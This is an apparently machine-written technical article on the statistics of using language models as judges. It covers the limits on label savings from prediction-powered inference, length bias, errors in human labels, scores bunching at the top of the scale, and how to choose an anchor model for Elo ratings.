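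The limit applies whenever the judge's raw agreement is no higher than that of a program that accepts every answer. As the example shows, this can be true even of a good judge if the model it grades is strong enough.

| Model's true accuracy | Judge's agreement with the truth | Does the limit apply? | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93.0% | No | 3.7 |
| 90% | 94.5% | No | 2.3 |
| 94.7% | 94.7% | Yes, just | 1.7 |
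| 98% | 94.9% | Yes | 1.3 |

When the model's accuracy is 98%, it gets 20 of every 1,000 answers wrong, but the judge rejects 49 correct ones. Most of the judge's rejections are therefore mistakes, and the rejection rate is a poor measure of how often the model fails.

The theorem also assumes that verdicts are pass or fail, that the labeled answers are a random sample, and that the method doesn't use the content of the questions to predict where the judge will err. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to judges that return probabilities, but only for the tuned method and under a similar condition. The theorem doesn't cover methods that accept some bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which introduces a small bias but reduces random error. The paper's basic method lowered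 the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and a version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the maximum gain from pass-or-fail verdicts stayed below a factor of two, except when the best judges graded a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the judges had no reference solutions and graded answers by comparing them with their own.

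Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) got even less favorable results with newer models. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, eight models judged one another's multiple-choice answers, again without references. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, it did so in none. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as marking a random sample by hand.

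Part of this poor result comes from the correction formula Choi and colleagues used, which can do much worse than the labels alone. The tuned method would give a weak judge little weight, so with enough labels it should roughly match the labels alone in the pairings where the formula did worse.

### Whether a reference removes the limit

Dorner and colleagues assume that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, but note that savings can be larger when judging is much easier. A reference solution often makes judging easier. If the judge makes *ε* times as many errors as the model, where *ε* is at most 1, the limit on savings rises to 2/*ε*.

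Google DeepMind's judge of short mathematical answers made 9 errors in grading 800 solutions, 275 of which were wrong. The correlation between its verdicts and the human ones was 0.975, for a maximum gain of about 20. At that gain, one human label used with the judge could be as informative as 20 used alone. The estimate is rough because it is based on only nine errors.

Judges have been similarly accurate on other short-answer tests. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, GPT-5 marked answers against the correct answer, which was included in its prompt. On 70,431 answers to questions with whole-number solutions, it agreed with a rule-based program 99.31% of the time. The limit would apply to this judge only for models that are right more than about 99% of the time. However, these answers were easy to mark, because the sample included only those in which the program could find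 a final answer.

Longer answers are harder to judge. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and agreed on 88.3% of them. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that the raters accepted, and some of these answers were correct but incomplete. Overall, the judge accepted 62.1% of the answers, while the raters accepted 72.0%. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, the limit would apply to any model with an accuracy above about 87%.

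The references also have to be right more often than the model. If 5% of them are wrong, even a judge that compares answers with them perfectly has a sensitivity of only 95%. The limit then applies to models above about 95% accuracy, and the maximum gain for a model at 98% is only 1.4. Good references can remove the limit for most models on short-answer questions, but it returns as a model's error rate approaches that of the references.

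### Comparisons can't separate quality from bias

An evaluator who has only pairwise verdicts might try to remove a bias without human labels. Suppose a judge likes long answers. The obvious approach is to add a bonus for length to the Bradley-Terry model and let the data determine its size:

P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*s*ₐ − *s*ᵦ + *c*(*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ)]))

Here *s* is an answer's quality, *x* is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and *c* is the bonus for length. In July 2026, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, showed that the verdicts contain no information about the size of the bonus. Suppose the judge prefers a long answer to a short one 73% of the time. All of these explanations fit equally well:

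| Explanation | Quality of the long answer | Quality of the short answer | Bonus for length | Predicted preference for the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 2 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Equal quality, some bias | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Worse answer, strong bias | 0 | 1 | 2 | 73% |

If we add any number *δ* to the quality of every long answer and subtract *δ* from the judge's bonus for long answers, the two changes cancel in every comparison and the predicted preferences stay the same. More comparisons or more answers don't help determine the bonus, because each answer has its own unknown quality. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where 26 times as many comparisons provided no additional information about the bonus.

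Software that fits this model still estimates the bonus, but the estimate comes from a starting assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. When Xu and colleagues constructed answers for which this was true, the adjustment helped five cheaper judges find many more of the five best answers in each set of 30. The best current judges had little length bias and did not improve. On two existing datasets, SummEval and Nectar, the same adjustment made the rankings worse, which Xu and colleagues attribute to a link between quality and length. When the two are linked, removing the advantage of long answers also removes some credit for real quality.

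Position bias is easier to measure because the evaluator can show the judge the same two answers in both orders. Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to length by writing the same content in a short and a long version. Since the two versions are equal in quality, any systematic preference must come from the presentation. GPT-4o mini preferred the longer version in every pair.

Human labels are the other way to correct a judge's bias. Xu and colleagues use a small set of answers with trusted quality scores to check whether the adjustment improves the ranking, and recommend at least 10 such answers for each judge, type of bias and task. A single reference solution isn't enough to measure the bias, even if its quality is known, because it fixes the zero point of the scale but leaves the size of the judge's bonus for length unknown. Two answers of known quality and different lengths would be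 enough in principle, given enough comparisons.

### Errors in the human labels

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. If people make mistakes, the corrected score approaches the share of answers that people accept, which may differ from the share that are correct.

If a model is right 98% of the time, and human markers wrongly reject 2% of correct answers and wrongly accept 10% of wrong ones, they accept 96.2% of its answers (0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.10). The model's error rate then appears to be 3.8%, almost twice the true rate of 2%, and collecting more labels of the same quality doesn't correct this.

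These errors also distort the judge's measured specificity. In 1,000 answers, the markers would reject about 18 wrong answers and 20 correct ones. A judge with a true specificity of 90% would reject 16 of those 18 wrong answers and one of the 20 correct ones. Its measured specificity would be about 46%, mostly because the markers wrongly rejected the 20 correct answers.

Error rates of 2% or 3% are realistic for human labels. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 verdicts on single criteria. If they made independent errors at the same rate, each was wrong about 2.8% of the time. Any errors they shared would add to that rate.

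Choi and colleagues extend the correction formula to human verdicts, for cases where the evaluator knows how often people wrongly accept and reject answers. When the human labels are also used to measure a judge, Choi and colleagues have to assume that people and the judge make mistakes independently.

That assumption is doubtful, because some answers are hard for everyone to judge. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a judge with a reference checked responses for inappropriate agreement with the user and matched the human majority on 275 of 299. The 24 disagreements were concentrated among responses that people also found ambiguous.

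People and judges can also make the same errors because they use the same reference. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two annotators marked 400 short answers against the datasets' reference answers. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.95, and with the judge at 0.97 and 0.93. This is good evidence that the judge compared answers with references accurately, but a wrong reference could have misled all three. Finding errors in the references requires at least some labels from experts who solve the question or check the source themselves.

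Some methods still control the error rate when human labels contain random errors, but they accept fewer of the judge's verdicts. *SCOPE* (2026) accepts a judge's pairwise verdict only when the judge seems confident enough to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. When the researchers randomly reversed 5% to 20% of the human labels, the error rate stayed below the 10% limit, but the method accepted fewer verdicts, and often almost none when 20% of the labels were reversed. Random reversals are a mild test because errors that people share with the judge would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

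A second marker and an expert who settles disagreements can reduce label errors. Rechecking only the answers on which the judge and the first marker disagree takes less work, but it leaves their shared errors uncorrected and overstates the judge's accuracy, so the evaluator should also recheck a random sample of the answers on which they agree.

### How many labels are enough

Arawjo recommends 30 or more human labels for each model or condition, and treats 15 as the minimum. The judge's squared correlation with the labels should be at least 0.4. In simulations, that was enough to make the labels as informative as about 1.5 times as many labels without the judge. A judge with a squared correlation below about 0.2 isn't worth using.

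These numbers are the minimum the statistical method needs. They can be far too small for measuring a strong model, because a random sample of its answers will contain few wrong ones.

| Model's true accuracy | Expected wrong answers in 30 labels | Chance that all 30 are correct | Expected wrong answers in 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | almost 0% | 80 |
| 90% | 3 | 4% | 20 |
| 98% | 0.6 | 55% | 4 |

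If a model answers 98% of questions correctly, a set of 30 labeled answers will more often than not contain no wrong ones, so the evaluator learns nothing about the judge's specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the labeled set to make the estimate as precise as possible. But as Choi and colleagues note, nobody knows which answers are wrong until they are checked, so finding enough wrong answers may require many more labels.

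A small sample can also produce perfect agreement by chance. A judge with a 5% error rate has about a 21% chance of matching all 30 correct labels in a sample, and prediction-powered inference would then treat the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to the labeled set, one false acceptance and one false rejection, and reporting that they were added.

How the evaluator chooses the labeled answers matters as much as how many there are. The evaluator should pick them at random and should not also use them to improve the judge's prompt. Otherwise, the judge will do better on the labeled answers than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

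Better sampling can sometimes reduce the number of labels needed, even without a judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions by the model's stated confidence and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 250 labels to match the smaller error. The method helped even though the model's stated confidence was often wrong.

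The number of labels needed depends on the precision required. If a model's accuracy is about 98%, estimating it with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 780 labels without a judge. The judge from the worked example would reduce this to about 610 at best.

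## Why scores bunch at the top of the scale

When most answers score near the maximum, the scores no longer separate strong answers from one another. Researchers call this loss of distinction a ceiling effect. It has four common causes, which can look identical in a results table:

- The answers really are near perfect.
- The judge is too generous.
- The reference defines full marks, so a better answer earns nothing extra.
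- The judge rejects some correct answers, so even a perfect model scores below 100%.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are alike for some other reason, such as noise or an insensitive test, it calls the benchmark stagnated. The two are often hard to tell apart, because few benchmarks come with reliable estimates of their noise or highest attainable score.

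### Two averages of 9.6

Suppose the same judge marks 100 answers from each of two models on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge marks 10 | 90 | 80 |
| Remaining answers | 10, marked 6 | 20, marked 8 |
| Judge's average | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| What experts would give the remaining answers | 10 | 3 |
| Experts' average | 10.0 | 8.6 |

All of model A's answers are correct, but the judge takes 4 points off each of 10 answers because they use unusual methods. Model B makes a serious error in 20 answers, and the judge takes off only 2 points each time. The experts would put A ahead by 1.4 points. An evaluator who saw only the individual marks might even prefer B, because its lowest mark is 8 and A's is 6.

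### Answers that are near perfect

A test can be too easy for the models that take it. *SimGuide* (2026) used a benchmark to compare methods of telling an AI agent about a user's preferences. All five comparisons showed a clear difference when the agent's model was Llama 3.3 70B, three did with GPT-4o, and two did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude got the maximum score on most tasks under four of the six methods, which left little room for differences. *SimGuide* recommends reporting how many tasks reach the maximum score along with the average.

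Scores may bunch at the top because a model has mastered the test or because the judge overlooks the subtler mistakes of stronger models. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that answers are equally good. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that, on questions where scores had saturated, pairwise comparisons still predicted models' capability better than absolute scores did. The answers evidently still differed in ways the scores did not reflect.

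### Generous judges

The clearest evidence that judges score too generously comes from answers known to be wrong. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 70 research-level mathematics problems, each with one expert solution and nine model-written solutions, chosen so that four were correct and five were wrong. Four judges then scored the solutions from 1 to 10 without a reference. The two Qwen3 judges gave most solutions scores near 10, while the two GPT-OSS judges (open models from OpenAI) used much more of the scale. Since half the solutions to each problem were wrong, many of the Qwen3 judges' high scores were undeserved.

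Bunched scores can still contain a usable ranking. Son and colleagues ran each judge 64 times on every solution. Using all the runs, the larger Qwen judge ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 69.5% of the time (counting ties as half), close to the larger GPT-OSS judge's 71.4%. Averaging many runs can separate solutions by small differences, such as 9.8 against 9.6. With only one whole-number score per solution, many of these pairs would probably have tied.

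Ties are common when each answer gets a single score. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, again without references. GPT-4 had preferred one answer in each pair, but some judges gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. These averages alone don't prove that the judges were generous, since a rejected answer may still be good, but the ties show how often the ratings failed to separate the two answers. The table gives the results for two judges, calculated from the published agreement rates.

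| Judge and scale | Preferred answer scored higher | Tie | Rejected answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale reduced ties for both judges but helped only Llama, whose share of correct choices rose by 11.1 points and share of wrong choices by 4.3. InternLM's correct and wrong shares rose by 17.4 and 17.8 points, about what random tie-breaking would produce. A wider spread of scores therefore does not by itself show that a judge has become better at telling answers apart.

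Judges that rank answers about equally well can still differ in strictness, as on K-Bench. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges mark the same 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most generous judges were 219 points apart, although all 12 had similar correlations with human marks (0.47 to 0.56). Switching to another version of a judge shifted the marks by up to 133 points, so scores can move toward or away from the ceiling even when the answers stay the same.

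A generous judge bunches scores at the top because the scale has a maximum. If a judge added 219 points to every essay on a 1,000-point scale, all essays that deserved 781 or more would get 1,000. Subtracting 219 points afterwards would correct the scores below the maximum, but it couldn't restore the differences among the best essays.

### The reference as an upper limit

A judge that only checks whether an answer matches the reference can't reward an answer for being better than the reference. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, uses a prompt under which a response counts as correct only if its final answer means the same as the reference. This is a problem for summaries and translations, since some machine translations are already better than the human reference, but not for numerical answers, which can't be better than correct.

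Judging by similarity to the reference can penalize a better answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes RefMatch, a prompt that tells the judge to choose whichever of two outputs is more similar to the reference. A judge that followed this exactly would prefer a copy of the reference to any improvement on it. The paper reports that emphasizing the reference made judges more accurate than earlier methods. That is plausible when most candidates are worse than the reference, but the advantage should shrink as the candidates improve.

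An answer can also lose marks for choosing different content. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge looked for factual errors in summaries. It wrongly flagged 31% of the correct material when given only the source article, and 70% when also given a reference summary. The paper's explanation is that good summaries legitimately differ in what they include, so a correct sentence may have no counterpart in the reference. If a judge treats such differences as faults, the scores of excellent summaries may bunch somewhat below the maximum.

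### Correct answers marked wrong

A judge that rejects 5% of correct answers limits even a perfect model to a score of 95%. Models near this limit seem to stop improving even if they are still getting better.

The same judge can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. The rest came from rejecting correct answers, including mathematical solutions with uncommon notation or unusual derivations.

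Faulty questions lower the limit further. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 mathematics problems. The team edited 647 problems and tagged 247 as non-standard, for instance because they asked for a proof or had no reference answer. If no model could earn a mark on those 247, the highest possible score on the full set would be 94.4%, even with a perfect judge. The team also had experts recheck disputed verdicts, and identified judge errors as another cause of apparent saturation.

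### Summaries the judge couldn't separate

*Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari et al., 2026), a study from the software company ServiceNow, shows how several of these causes can overlap. The researchers were choosing a model to summarize documents in commercial products when they noticed that their judge gave every candidate nearly the same scores. They tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 445 contracts and on text from 235 screenshots in bug reports. The judge scored each summary on faithfulness, completeness, understandability and hallucination, where a high hallucination score means little invented content.

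Fahimi and colleagues then built a replacement called a Semantic Scaffold. GPT-4.1 reads the source once and lists its facts, the questions it answers and the details of the people, products or other entities in it. The model labels each fact and question as a main point or a supporting detail, then checks every summary against the same lists. The table shows the scores on the contracts.

| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model | Range |
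|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: hallucination | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.002 |
| Judge: understandability | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.025 |
| Judge: faithfulness | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.057 |
| Judge: completeness | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Scaffold: entity details | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Scaffold: facts | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Scaffold: questions | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

The new measures spread the models out much more, but they added little information about the ranking, because the judge's completeness score alone already gave most of the order. On the contracts, the facts and questions measures put the eight models in the same order as completeness, except that two Gemini models tied. The entity measure also swapped Claude and GPT-4.1. GPT-4o accounts for much of the spread. Without it, the ranges of the three scaffold measures shrink to between 0.11 and 0.18, compared with 0.08 for completeness.

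The near-perfect hallucination scores may have been correct. A separate fact check in the same study put the accuracy of the contract summaries between 0.95 and 1.00. This check also relied on a model, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the summaries seldom contained invented claims and differed mainly in what they left out. Scores for different qualities can therefore bunch at the top for different reasons, even within the same evaluation.

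A wider range of scores is useful only if it reflects quality, and Fahimi and colleagues haven't yet compared their scores with human preferences. The facts measure is the share of main facts kept, multiplied by one minus the share of supporting facts kept. In one example, the source has four main facts and three supporting ones. A summary that keeps two main facts and one supporting fact scores 2/4 × (1 − 1/3), or 0.33. GPT-4o's summary keeps three main facts and two supporting ones, and scores 3/4 × (1 − 2/3), or 0.25. GPT-4o's summary scores lower despite keeping more of the main facts, which makes sense only if readers dislike the extra detail. Human-written summaries of the screenshots scored 0.40 on this measure, below seven of the eight models.

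The judge's hallucination scores dropped by about 5 points out of 10 on average when five models had to summarize groups of related documents in 100 words. Fahimi and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge wrongly counting omitted details as invented ones.

### How to find the cause

Four checks can tell the causes of bunching apart. In each one, the judge or a group of experts assesses answers whose quality the evaluator knows or can establish.

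| Check | What a good judge does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the reference as a candidate | Gives it full marks | A lower mark means that the judge is too strict or the reference is flawed |
| Submit answers known to be weaker | Gives them clearly lower marks | They score almost as high as the models' answers |
| Plant errors of increasing seriousness | Takes off more marks for worse errors | Marks hardly change until the error is extreme |
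| Have experts reread the failed answers | Has failed only wrong answers | Many failed answers are correct |

If the judge's prompt contains the reference, submitting that reference as an answer is an easy test, because the judge only has to match two identical texts. A second expert's answer is a better test of whether the judge accepts good answers that look different. The evaluator can also submit answers that experts consider better than the reference. If these score no higher than a copy of the reference, the scale cannot measure improvement beyond it.

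Mehrabi and colleagues ran a version of the second check in their study of prompts in 27 languages. Most of the texts they gave their judges were human-written references, and the scores bunched near the top. The texts may have been good, or the judges may have given high marks to everything, so the researchers had three of the judges score real model outputs from AfroBench, a benchmark of African languages. The table gives average scores out of 5 for translation and summarization together, with standard deviations in parentheses.

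| Judge | Human references | Real model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 4.35 (0.68) | 3.68 (1.41) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.42 (0.61) | 3.35 (1.03) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.31 (0.72) | 3.32 (1.18) |

The real outputs scored 0.7 to 1.1 points lower than the references and varied more, so the high scores for the references probably reflect their quality. A judge that gave high marks to everything would have scored both sets about the same. But the result doesn't show that these judges could tell two excellent translations apart, because the gap between human references and machine output in African languages can be large. Some of the extra variation may also come from the judges' errors. On a separate set of African-language translations, the judges' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.22 to 0.46.

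Planting errors in answers gives a finer test of the judge because the evaluator controls how bad each answer is. Suppose experts would give an answer 9 with a trivial slip, 7 with a missing condition and 3 with a wrong conclusion. A judge that gives these versions 10, 9 and 8 has compressed a six-point difference into two. If the judge's scores stay close to the experts' and the models still average 9.6, the models' answers are probably near perfect, at least for the kinds of error tested.

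Reviewing a judge's mistakes shows whether it is too strict or too lenient. In *RUMBA* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems remember their users, a linguist examined the cases where two judges disagreed with human annotators. POLLUX tended to be too strict and marked 19 correct answers as incomplete, while DeepSeek-R1 was too lenient and marked 21 wrong answers as correct. Error rates alone would not have shown this difference, because the two judges disagreed with the annotators on similar shares of the questions, 5.0% and 6.2%.

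Some disputed cases have no clear answer even after a second reading. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a judging procedure rejected 76 of 1,000 proofs that a human grader had passed, and passed 45 that the grader had failed. GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of these proofs without seeing the earlier grades, and the results suggested that the judge was not clearly wrong about many of them. Some disagreements depended on whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. The scale also contributed to the disagreements. The human grader had given 32 of the 45 wrongly passed proofs a 4 or 5 out of 7, but the judge could choose only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a 6 counted as a pass.

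Experts also need to reread more than the answers with the lowest marks. In the example with two averages of 9.6, rereading only the answers marked 6 would raise model A's average to 10 and leave model B's at 9.6. The experts would have to read the answers marked 8 to find B's errors.

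## How to tell strong answers apart when scores bunch

When strong answers get similar scores, an evaluator has to collect more information about the answers to tell them apart, because spreading the same scores over a wider scale adds no information.

### Why a longer scale doesn't help

Suppose two models are each compared with human professionals on GDPval's 220 tasks. Model A wins 95% of its comparisons and model B wins 98%. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these win rates into Elo ratings about 510 and 675 points above the professionals' rating. A gap of 3 percentage points near the 100% maximum becomes a gap of about 165 points on the Elo scale, which has no upper limit.

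The larger number is no more certain than the smaller one. Model A lost about 11 comparisons and model B about 4, so a few different verdicts could erase the gap. For a win rate *p* over *n* comparisons, the standard error of the Elo rating is about

174 / √(*n* × *p*(1 − *p*))

This gives 54 for A and 84 for B. If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(54² + 84²), or about 100.

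| Scale | Model A | Model B | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 95% | 98% | 3 points | 1.7 points | 1.7 |
| Elo, above the professionals | 510 | 675 | 165 | 99 | 1.7 |

On both scales, B is probably better, but the gap is smaller than the usual threshold of about two standard errors. A remedy for bunching has to make the gap larger relative to its standard error.

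### Finer scores from the same judge

A judge that gives two answers the same mark may still lean toward one of them. Suppose a judge marks two answers many times on a scale from 1 to 10 and gives these marks:

| | Share of 8s | Share of 9s | Share of 10s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 9.2 |
| Answer B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 8.8 |

If the judge marks each answer once, the answers tie 42% of the time, and B scores higher 13% of the time. Averaging repeated marks makes the difference easier to detect. With 18 runs per answer, the gap of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.2.

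An evaluator can sometimes get the same average from a single run. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, including each possible mark. A probability-weighted score multiplies each mark by its probability and adds the results:

score = Σ *i* × P(mark = *i*)

If the probabilities match the shares in the table, the scores are 9.2 and 8.8 straight away.

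Girrbach and colleagues tested this on ten sets of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair labeled as better. They also asked the judge whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The table shows how often five judges scored the better answer higher. They broke ties between ordinary marks at random.

| Judge | Ordinary mark, 1 to 10 | Probability-weighted mark | Probability of "yes" |
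|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% |

Weighting helped three judges by 4 to 6 points but made Qwen3 14B worse. On JudgeBench, the test of objective correctness, it fell from 61% to 43%, worse than guessing. Prometheus, a model fine-tuned as a judge, didn't follow the new prompts at all. An evaluator should therefore try the method on labeled pairs before relying on it.

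When the probabilities were misleading, Girrbach and colleagues still got useful scores by training a small classifier on the judge's internal activations. The classifier reached 78% for Qwen3 14B and 73% for Prometheus. This method requires access to the judge's internals and a set of training pairs.

Probability weighting needs only one call per answer, but the judge model's provider has to reveal the probabilities, and in these tests the judge had to give its mark without reasoning first. Repeated marking works with any judge whose marks vary, though 18 runs cost 18 times as much as one.

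Neither method corrects an error that the judge makes every time. The judges that Son and colleagues tested on research-level mathematics were still often wrong after 64 runs per solution.

Scoring each solution by how much it helped a model solve related problems worked better than having the model judge it, and took about the same amount of computing. The model received the candidate solution as a worked example and then tried to solve related problems with known answers. Its accuracy on those problems became the candidate's score, since a correct solution should help more than a wrong one. With GPT-OSS 120B, this method ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 79.6% of the time, up from 71.4% when the same model acted as a judge. With the larger Qwen3 model, the rate rose only from 69.5% to 71.4%.

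The extra information comes from the known answers to the related problems, and experts have to supply those answers. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each set of one main problem, up to two related problems, and their solutions. The score also depends on how instructive a solution is, so a correct but very brief proof could score below a longer proof with a small error.

None of these judges was given a reference solution. If a judge has a reference and returns only "correct" or "incorrect", the probability it assigns to "correct" measures its confidence that the two answers match. Two correct answers could get 99% and 90% because the second uses unusual notation. Ranking answers by this probability would favor those that resemble the reference.

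### An anchor of similar strength

Comparing every model with every other soon takes a lot of judging, since 22 models form 231 pairs. Many benchmarks therefore compare all models with one fixed model, the anchor. If the anchor is much weaker or stronger than the rest, nearly every comparison has the same result, so the results do little to distinguish the other models.

In the example with models A and B, the professionals are a poor anchor because they lose almost every time. With an anchor halfway between the two models, A would win about 38% of its comparisons and B about 62%. The Elo gap would still be 165 points, but its standard error would drop from about 100 to 34. Getting the same precision with the professionals as the anchor would take about 8.5 times as many tasks.

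*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of anchor affects the ranking of models. The researchers took 22 models' answers to the 750 requests in Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult questions and creative writing. Five judges compared every pair of models on every request, making 866,250 comparisons. The researchers could then use each model in turn as the anchor and check the resulting ranking against the one from all pairs.

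With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the two rankings agreed best when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model (Kendall's tau of 0.96). They agreed least (0.82) when the anchor was o3, the strongest model, which beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests. The weakest models were also poor anchors.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a request informative for two models if the models get different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of requests were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3-mini, the best anchor by this measure. Some of the 500 requests that o3 always won still separated two losing models, because the verdicts also distinguished slight wins from clear ones. The paper is therefore too pessimistic in describing those requests as wasted. If they had all been uninformative, the share for o3 could not have exceeded about a third, well below the 45% reported.

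The share of informative requests determines how large a benchmark has to be. The table shows the size needed for an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The first column gives the share of informative requests on which the better model does better.

| Better model's share | Informative requests needed | Total requests with o3-mini as anchor | Total requests with o3 as anchor |
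|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Even with the best anchor, Arena-Hard's 750 requests are too few to detect a 55% win rate reliably. A statistical test that also uses the size of each win needs somewhat fewer requests, 930 instead of 1,143 for an anchor of average informativeness.

A small trial is enough to find a good anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated each anchor's informativeness from ten requests. When the trial included at least eight models, the estimates correlated above 0.91 with the results from the full benchmark. The strongest and weakest models consistently ranked among the three worst anchors in the trial.

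The word "mediocrity" in the paper's title can mislead, because the best anchor is mid-ranked only relative to the models being compared. An evaluator ranking five leading models needs an anchor about as strong as they are, and that anchor has to change as models improve. With only three models, an evaluator doesn't need an outside anchor, since comparing all three pairs takes no more judgments than comparing each model with a fourth.

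A better anchor also can't correct the judge's own preferences. It brings the result closer to the ranking the judge would produce by comparing every pair, but that ranking may still be wrong. When DeepSeek-V3 compared every pair, its ranking had a tau of only 0.50 with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

### From win rates against people to ratings among models

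An evaluator can also compare the models with one another instead of with a single opponent. Artificial Analysis does this in GDPval-AA, where model judges compare two models' work on GDPval's 220 public tasks and don't use the professional's work.

The firm first spreads comparisons evenly over tasks, judges and opponents to get a rough rating for each model. It then mostly pairs models with similar ratings. This is efficient because the information in a comparison is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that one model wins. A comparison between evenly matched models provides about 13 times as much information as one where the stronger model wins 98% of the time.

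This removes the ceiling, but the best models can still be too close to separate. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the top three are Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, and a 9-point lead implies a win rate of about 51%. The ratings do separate Claude Opus 5.5 from Claude Opus 5, which is fifteenth at 1730. That gap implies a win rate of about 69%.

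Because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, version 2.1 fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600 and fits every other model's rating relative to it. Fixing a different model's rating instead would shift every rating by the same amount and leave the gaps between models unchanged. DeepSeek is a weaker kind of anchor than o3 was in the Arena-Hard experiment, because the other models don't all have to compete with it directly.

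Version 2.1 also changed how the firm calculates the ratings, which can change the gaps between models. The new method, Crowd-BT, adds an estimate of the judges' quality to the Bradley-Terry model. The usual form of Crowd-BT assumes that judges reverse some share of verdicts by mistake. Suppose a model wins 90% of its comparisons and judges reverse 5% of verdicts. Its true win rate is then (0.90 − 0.05)/(1 − 2 × 0.05), or 94.4%, and its lead grows from 382 to 492 Elo points with no new comparisons. The larger gap may be a better estimate, but it doesn't make the comparisons more precise. Artificial Analysis reports that the order of the models stayed largely the same.

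When the fixed point is a model, the rating no longer measures how a model's work compares with a person's. A 50% win rate in GDPval, with ties counted as half, meant that experts preferred the model's work as often as the professional's. A rating of 1866 means that a model should beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 82% of the time, before allowing for judge errors. It doesn't show whether either model's work is good enough to use.

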